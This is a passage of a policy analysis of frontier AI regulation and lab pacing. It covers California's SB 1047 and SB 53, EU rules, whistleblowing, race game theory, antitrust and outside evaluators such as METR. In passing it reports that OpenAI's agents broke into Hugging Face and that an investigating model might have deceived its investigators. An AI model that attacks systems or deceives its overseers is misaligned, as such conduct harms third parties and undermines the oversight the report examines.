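| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the company's plan | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the company's plan |
| Perjury for false certification | Yes | Remove | Removed |
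| Uniform prices for compute and models | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Broad | Remove | Narrower |
| State rules for auditors | Optional guidance | None | Binding |

Anthropic got much of what it wanted, but legislators refused the longer reporting deadline and made the rules for auditors stricter. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original". It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain.

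### OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected

The amendments did not win over the other large labs. On the same day as Anthropic's letter, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener it opposed the bill because Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle weapons risks, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state.

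Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans about weapons. But it had not explained why any of the duties would be unworkable. Its preference for federal rules would also have been more persuasive if Congress had been close to passing them. Anthropic had told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time, and more than two years later Congress still had not passed such a law.

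Meta was mainly concerned about open models, and told lawmakers that developers could not safely publish a model's weights if they might be liable for what strangers did with them. This objection was more specific than OpenAI's, and the August amendments partly addressed it. They limited a developer's responsibility to harms that its model had caused or materially enabled, and anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model had no duties under the bill.

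Google also wrote to lawmakers to oppose the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters. After the veto, Google told The Verge that it joined "many small and larger developers" in thanking Newsom.

Opposition extended well beyond the labs. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

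### Why the governor vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill on 29 September. He thought it could create "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also wanted regulation to be based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

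Newsom did not accept OpenAI's central argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's size threshold is hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53 exactly a year later, since that law uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded start-up with no products could avoid most of them. A rough threshold may matter less when a law mostly requires disclosure. If so, his real objection to SB 1047 was probably how demanding its duties were, at least as much as how it chose which models to cover.

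### What came back in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener built SB 53 around it. Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

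SB 53 began as a narrower bill than SB 1047, and legislators narrowed it further. In July, the bill gained a yearly outside audit requirement, delayed until 2030 to give enough auditors time to set up in business, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

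New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments, enacted in 2026, dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

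| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | From 2030 | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Disclose whether it exists | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
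| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Staff who work on serious risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Transparency requirements survived best. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses SaferAI's complaint that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. But developers may still lower their standards. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law did not require Anthropic to keep that promise.

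Two less visible cuts also matter. The summer version required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. Under the final law, they send confidential summaries to a state agency, so the public learns less about internal use, the stage at which Apollo Research expects some of the worst dangers to appear. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Companies must report the theft of a model's weights only once someone has died or been injured, and by then the state may have lost its best chance to prevent the harm.

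Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It preferred the bill's disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The final law resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Companies write their own plans, the state mostly enforces honesty and compliance, and there is no new AI regulator. The law also includes the 15-day deadline and leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules, two changes the legislature had refused in 2024.

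But Anthropic had also wanted companies to share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans were poor, and had called this the core of its proposal. SB 53 has no such provision. In August 2024 Anthropic warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own plans but does not penalise them for writing weak ones. In this respect the law is weaker than what Anthropic had offered to accept a year earlier. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for government power to block releases, which would go well beyond either bill.

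### Europe required outside evaluation, with exceptions

The European Union started from a stronger position because its AI Act was already law. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft a code of practice explaining how developers of the most capable general-purpose models could comply. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on the drafts.

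Civil society groups and researchers who took part wanted independent evaluators to assess the riskiest models before release. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, largely met this demand. Its safety chapter requires a developer to use qualified external evaluators in addition to running its own tests. A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through it, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified.

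These exceptions have some justification, since there are few qualified evaluators and retesting a nearly identical model may reveal little. But the developer makes the initial decision about whether an exception applies. It also sets its own acceptable level of risk, so evaluators can inform a release decision but not make it. The groups got most of the outside testing they wanted, but the code diluted their demand if its essential point was that no developer could avoid testing.

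OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

Besides keeping outside evaluation, the Act gives European officials powers that California left out. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

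### What happened to the "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of the thirteen remained anonymous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, was one of the organisers. He had left OpenAI without signing an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

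The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks that worried AI researchers were perfectly legal to create. They asked companies to accept four principles:

| Principle | What companies did | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that prevent criticism over risks | OpenAI and Anthropic gave up enforcing such terms against former staff | No contracts that stop covered staff from reporting to authorities |
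| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Internal reporting channels | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public while protecting trade secrets | General statements in favour of debate | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who share confidential information publicly after other routes fail | No known promise | Nothing |

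The letter probably doesn't deserve credit for OpenAI's change, because OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from their agreements in May 2024, after press reports about the terms caused an outcry. In July, a month after the letter, Anthropic acknowledged similar terms in some of its severance agreements and said it would not enforce them. It later committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

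SB 53 responds to the letter's central complaint by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on data storage may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which again depends on a suspected violation.

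SB 53 also protects reports to government officials and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. A lab has a reasonable interest in preventing employees from publishing its secrets whenever they disagree with a decision. To accommodate that interest, the letter made public disclosure a last resort. SB 53 omits that option, so an employee who goes public after officials ignore a warning must look elsewhere for protection.

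### Was this lobbying or ordinary compromise?

Legislators weaken many bills before passing them, and some of the cuts make the bills better. Removing the rule on uniform prices from SB 1047 was ordinary compromise. The rule had little to do with preventing catastrophes, start-ups as well as large companies objected to it, and the bill's sponsors did not treat its removal as a serious loss. "Dilution by lobbying" better describes cases where companies press for the removal of something the sponsors considered essential, and legislators have no good reason to agree except the companies' opposition.

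The loss of SB 53's audits fits that description best. The committee had already answered the main practical objection, a shortage of auditors, by delaying the audits until 2030. It then linked their removal to the bill's opponents, who included trade associations for large technology companies. Even so, the sponsors may have given up the audits to secure Newsom's signature after he vetoed SB 1047. That would be a compromise, though earlier lobbying had perhaps forced them to concede more.

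It is less clear whether Anthropic was responsible for the removal of SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had asked for it, but Calvin wrote that other people had also worried about the cost of a new bureaucracy. Legislators moved much of the division's work to another agency, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were simply following Anthropic's instructions.

A dated series of drafts and company letters would help separate the two explanations by showing whether an unusual request later appeared in the law. The 15-day deadline is a good request to trace because Anthropic proposed that exact figure in 2024. It was not the only practical option, since New York chose 72 hours. If people with no stake in the labs, such as university researchers, had independently asked for the same change, that would favor the other explanation, and a company's letter would explain less.

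Vote counts would be even more useful. If SB 53 already had enough votes with audits included, and Newsom had agreed to sign that version, removing the audits was not necessary for the bill to become law. Neither Newsom nor the legislature has published anything that would settle this. California requires lobbyists to report which bills they worked on and how much their clients spent, but not what they asked for in private meetings.

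## Is it true that one lab cannot slow down alone?

The reason the labs most often give for refusing to slow down is that a company that slows alone loses ground to its rivals and makes nobody safer. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs made the same argument in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 signed it, citing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

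The argument combines two claims: that slowing down would hurt the lab, and that it would do little good for the world. Either can be true without the other. For example, a delay might lose a lab customers and still stop its agents from attacking somebody. The second claim is strongest for dangers that would come from whoever first builds an extremely powerful system, because a rival may build the same thing a few months later. It is weakest for harm done by a lab's own models. OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face by being more careful, whatever its rivals were doing.

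Some industry leaders reject the claim about cost. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that every lab has a responsibility and an incentive to train its models safely, and "the ability to take its own actions". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia also thought each company should pace itself. Both men were arguing against a coordinated slowdown, and neither announced a slowdown at his own company. But if they are right, other labs can't use competition as an excuse for not slowing down.

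### Why two labs would race

Suppose there are only two labs, and each must choose to pace or race. The table gives invented scores for one lab, and the other lab has the same choices and scores.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival paces, the lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases, so both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a lab that trusts its rival to pace gains by racing. A penalty for racing would work if it reduced the lab's payoff by more than 1.

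These scores don't account for accidents. Let p be the probability that a lone racer causes a serious accident, and L the company's loss if it does. The lone racer's expected score is then 4 − pL. If p is 10% and L is 20, the expected loss is 2, so racing against a rival that paces scores 2, compared with 3 for pacing. Whenever pL is greater than 1, a company does better by pacing if its rival paces.

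Racing is still the best reply to racing, so a lab's choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 3q and racing is worth q(4 − pL) + (1 − q). Pacing is better when q is greater than 1 ÷ pL. The lab therefore has to be more than 50% sure that its rival will pace if the expected loss, pL, is 2, and more than 80% sure if it is 1.25.

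Labs in this second game need trust and verification more than punishment. Neither lab wants to race if its rival is pacing, so each mainly needs good evidence that the other is pacing, which embedded evaluators could provide. This is harder with more competitors. If a lab is 90% sure that each of five rivals will pace, and the rivals decide independently, it can be only 59% sure that all five will.

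The second game still gives each lab 1 when both race. If that outcome also carried an expected loss of more than 1, and a lab could avoid the loss by pacing, it should pace whatever its rival did. In their claim about benefit, the labs are in effect saying that pacing wouldn't avoid the loss, because the rival would cause the disaster anyway. That is plausible for a superintelligent system that nobody can control, but not for damages a court orders a company to pay for what its own agents did.

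The labs' estimates of pL seem to have risen in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This may help explain why both endorsed pacing in September. But L includes only the company's own losses, and most of the damage from such an attack would fall on other people. Racing could therefore be worthwhile for a company even when it is not for society. Liability law reduces this difference by making companies pay for some of the harm they cause.

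In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more elaborate race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Evaluators should therefore be careful about what they reveal, because disclosing how far ahead a lab is could make its rivals hurry, while confirming that it is keeping its safety promises could reassure them.

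### What three delays cost

Labs have sometimes slowed or withheld something on their own. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software first. Nine weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

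Anthropic gave up nine weeks of wider sales, but it was far enough ahead to wait. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The restriction also had a benefit even if rivals didn't stop, because defenders could repair their software while few attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI later took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, but it had its own reasons to be careful and may not have been copying Anthropic.

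OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did poorly on alignment tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it shipped a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

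Holding back GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI little commercially. It had been selling GPT-6 Astra since early September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. On 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It is unknown whether releasing GPT-6.1 would have put OpenAI first. No rival is known to have held back a model in response.

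Postponing its stock market listing may have cost OpenAI more. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed in November and raised $81 billion. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole cost to safety.

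Anthropic's November steps tested the argument more directly because the company presented them as pacing. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs were rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January.

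Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This may set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay, because those employees would otherwise have been making its next models more capable.

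The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares extended their early gain on the day of the announcement and closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed to the rise.

The effect on dangerous capabilities was probably much smaller than the delay itself. Lifland estimated that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continued would postpone them by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. He expected a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, he estimated, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

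Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are close behind, but it may barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. That supports this reading, since it is roughly what one would expect from a company that can wait a little alone but thinks the full wait would hurt it too much unless its rivals did the same.

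Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had already finished pretraining several models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, a whistleblower would probably expose it. That is some reassurance, but the evaluators already inside Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans.

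Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would follow. By early December, no rival was known to have announced a matching delay, but only a few days had passed. OpenAI had already lost time that autumn to its own safety problems, so the delay may have set Anthropic back less relative to its rivals than six weeks suggests.

| Model | What the company delayed | For how long | What continued |
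|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Nine weeks, until it released a similar model | Use by selected organisations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release, which it cancelled | Roughly two to six weeks, until GPT-6.2 | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's next Claude model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Sales of current models, and other research |

These cases refute the strongest version of the claim about cost, that a lab cannot slow down alone at all. They provide little evidence about whether a lab could survive a year-long halt, because the companies chose delays they thought they could survive and kept selling their existing models throughout.

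### David Sacks's dare

Late on 12 September, hours after the heads of the biggest labs endorsed pacing, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an election-season trick. He had spent the day highlighting the argument that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was challenging the labs to do something he considered harmful.

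The labs met part of the challenge. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra sixteen days later, and Anthropic followed with its evaluators and its November delay. Neither company adopted a limit comparable to the one Amodei wanted the law to impose.

Sacks's inference is too strong, though. In either version of the game, a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, so its refusal to make very large sacrifices alone is weak evidence that it is lying. Refusing even steps that require little sacrifice would be much better evidence, and Sacks was right to press for some action. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean W. Ball, who signed the July petition, as saying that most signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than the current one. A lab could begin to slow by that much without risking its survival.

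Some of Anthropic's defenders argue that it would be wrong to stop alone even if the company could afford it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagined that AI had about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moved quickly but only 60% if a less careful rival did. In that case, stopping would let the rival take the lead and raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

This is the best case for the claim about benefit, but it has two weaknesses. First, it compares racing only with stopping, and a lab has other options. If Anthropic can take an extra six weeks and keep its lead, it can be more careful without giving up the 80%. Second, every lab can make the same argument about itself. If three companies each believe they are the responsible one, all three will conclude they should stay in front. Anthropic made a similar judgement about careless competitors in February,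 when it removed its promise to pause.

### Does antitrust law forbid a joint pause?

If the labs can't slow down much on their own, they could agree to do it together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to improve their products more slowly could be such an agreement. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that specialists in competition law feared a collective slowdown would be unlawful.

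On 18 September, six days after the labs' leaders endorsed pacing, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI). They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs relied largely on the leaders' public replies to Amodei, and *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that they traced the alleged coordination back to the July petition.

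The plaintiffs may struggle to prove a deal. American courts usually require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike, and praising a rival's essay is not clearly a commitment to act. But if the labs signed an agreement to delay their models, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence.

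The lawsuit does not support a lab's refusal to slow down alone. The plaintiffs objected to what they called a "shortcut", in which competitors agree on restraint instead of each being accountable for its own conduct. They did not object to individual companies putting safety ahead of speed, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Alaga and Schuett foresaw this antitrust problem in 2023 and suggested that a mutual auditor could ease it by passing on test results, so that the labs didn't have to deal with each other directly. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a court can treat several contracts with the same middleman as an agreement between rivals. Courts are usually more tolerant of industry bodies that set safety standards through fair procedures, so a shared test would be easier to defend than a shared release date.

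The labs disagreed about how much of a barrier the law was. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman wrote that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation. AI companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's suspicion had some basis, since a broad exemption could also let the companies coordinate on matters that have little to do with safety.

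Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting a legal limit on the pace of development, because companies that each obey the law don't have to agree on a limit privately. The difficulty with antitrust law is therefore a good argument for regulation, but it does little to justify a lab doing nothing in the meantime.

### How much time does the lead over China allow?

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of the lead that American companies held over companies under authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If they slowed by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". He put the lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

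Suppose Chinese developers continue at their present speed and American labs slow down. Here is how long the lead would last:

| American labs' speed | Six-month lead lasts | Twelve-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half of normal | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete halt | 6 months | 12 months |

Pacing uses up American labs' lead over Chinese developers more gradually than a halt, but it doesn't gain more time in total. A year at half speed puts American labs six months behind their original schedule, as a six-month halt would. At that point, Chinese developers have caught up, and slowing further no longer delays the first dangerous system.

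Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, but by his own estimate of America's lead over China, an American slowdown could rarely gain more than one. To gain two, the United States would have to persuade China to slow down too, or hold it back.

Amodei favours trying both. Mowshowitz names three congressional bills on China's access to advanced chips that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees there are other ways to restrain China and thinks the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions.

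The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. But some developers improve their models by training them on the output of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If Chinese companies rely on this, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. A lab that raced ahead would also lose its lead if Chinese hackers stole its weights. Anthropic planned to spend part of its six-week delay making such theft less likely, so the delay might protect more of the American lead than it uses up.

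The argument from China is therefore a reasonable objection to a long halt by the United States alone, but a weak one to a delay of a few weeks. It also doesn't justify American labs racing one another. If they all slowed by the same six weeks, none would fall behind the others, and the delay would use between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Amodei describes.

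## How far have small safety organisations moved the labs?

Small safety organisations had been asking the labs to slow down since 2023. In the second half of 2026 the heads of the biggest labs said they agreed, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in. The organisations may not have caused these changes, because a lot else happened in those months and they had always been far weaker than the companies they were trying to change.

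### Budgets, pay and political money

METR's finances are the easiest to check, because American charities must publish their tax returns. It took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, and it has since raised much more than that.

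| Organisation | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Spending in 2024 | $8.2 million |
| METR | Donors' recent commitments | About $71 million |
| MIRI | Target of its late 2025 fundraiser | $6 million |
| Anthropic | Money raised in its November 2026 listing | $81 billion |

Anthropic raised more than 1,100 times as much in one listing as donors had promised METR. These figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and Anthropic's in the thousands. Apollo Research is now a company, so it doesn't have to publish a charity's tax return. It put six people on its OpenAI pilot, as METR did at Anthropic.

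In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that the difference in pay would undermine evaluators working inside a lab. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and reasoned that anyone doing the same work there for a fifth of the money would eventually apply to Anthropic. METR now pays much more than a fifth of that salary. The best-paid person in its 2024 return received less than $280,000. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it advertised a cyberforensics job at $402,048 to $578,583. One hire at the top of that range would have cost 7% of METR's 2024 spending. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it competes directly with the labs for staff, and that fundraising partly limits whom it can recruit.

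The industry also outspends safety groups in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own political groups. Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Much of the known money on the safety side therefore came from a frontier lab, and the small organisations rely on it to counter spending by people at other labs.

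### METR investigates OpenAI

Small organisations can match a lab only in expertise. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

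OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked self-reflection, especially about the company's decisions and safety culture. He learned far more from METR's account of how the agents had behaved, in which three people disclosed information that OpenAI, with its thousands of employees, had not made public.

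They did it largely on OpenAI's terms, though. Ottenheimer, a security specialist who is scathing about METR, listed the conditions:

- On the first two visits the investigators worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They got the full set on the third.
- By agreement, they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training.
- OpenAI could redact the report, and the investigators accepted some of its suggestions about emphasis and tone.
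- They analysed the transcripts with an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident, using about $400,000 of donated credits.

The last condition is the strangest, and METR acknowledged that the model could have deceived them. Ottenheimer considers all this disqualifying, which seems too harsh, since METR disclosed the problems and still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But the conditions did give OpenAI a large say in which questions the investigators could answer.

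### What evaluators need from the labs

METR's access had improved a great deal in three years, and few other small organisations can point to such a clear change. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, there was no formal expectation that they would affect a release, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It asked people not to say that it had audited either model. By October 2026, it could publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval.

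A lab can still withdraw an evaluator's access to its models. Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR doesn't comfortably meet that standard. METR refuses the labs' money but uses their models for free, and it can't assess unreleased models unless the labs grant it access. Gyges compares the free access to cash, since access to models is the main product the labs sell.

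Gyges also traces METR's funding, which recently included $10 million from a programme at RAND. RAND got the money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits he can't prove it. The argument from access is stronger because it doesn't depend on a hidden understanding.

METR depends on labs inviting it back, but it has still published its doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold and its estimate of the company's acceleration. Outsiders can't know what it might have published without that dependence. Apollo has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it sells evaluations, and a company that dislikes the results can buy them elsewhere.

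### Can public scores embarrass a lab?

Organisations without access can still publish scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. He listed steps labs should take to avert extreme risks, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, and used public information to grade each company on them. He stopped maintaining the site in 2025, apparently because he had concluded it was changing little inside the companies. Such a scorecard works only if someone at the lab cares about a low score, and a few careful outside readers may not be enough to make that happen.

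The Future of Life Institute had more money and publicity for its AI Safety Index. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the companies at first showed almost no interest in the institute's survey, but that five of the nine completed it for the July 2026 edition. He said the survey was already affecting their internal discussions. Tegmark has an interest in believing this, and answering a questionnaire takes a company little effort. The same edition found that four labs had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, despite years of grading.

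Publicity has worked better when it concerned one specific, embarrassing fact. OpenAI began releasing former employees from their exit agreements within days of the press reports in May 2024. It could do this by letter and lost little, whereas improving a poor grade for "existential safety" would take years of expensive work.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Lab staff have leverage that outsiders don't, because a company has trouble replacing its best researchers. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition, and OpenAI endorsed it. But two months later the company got rid of researchers who worked closely with outsiders.

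The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals to METR.

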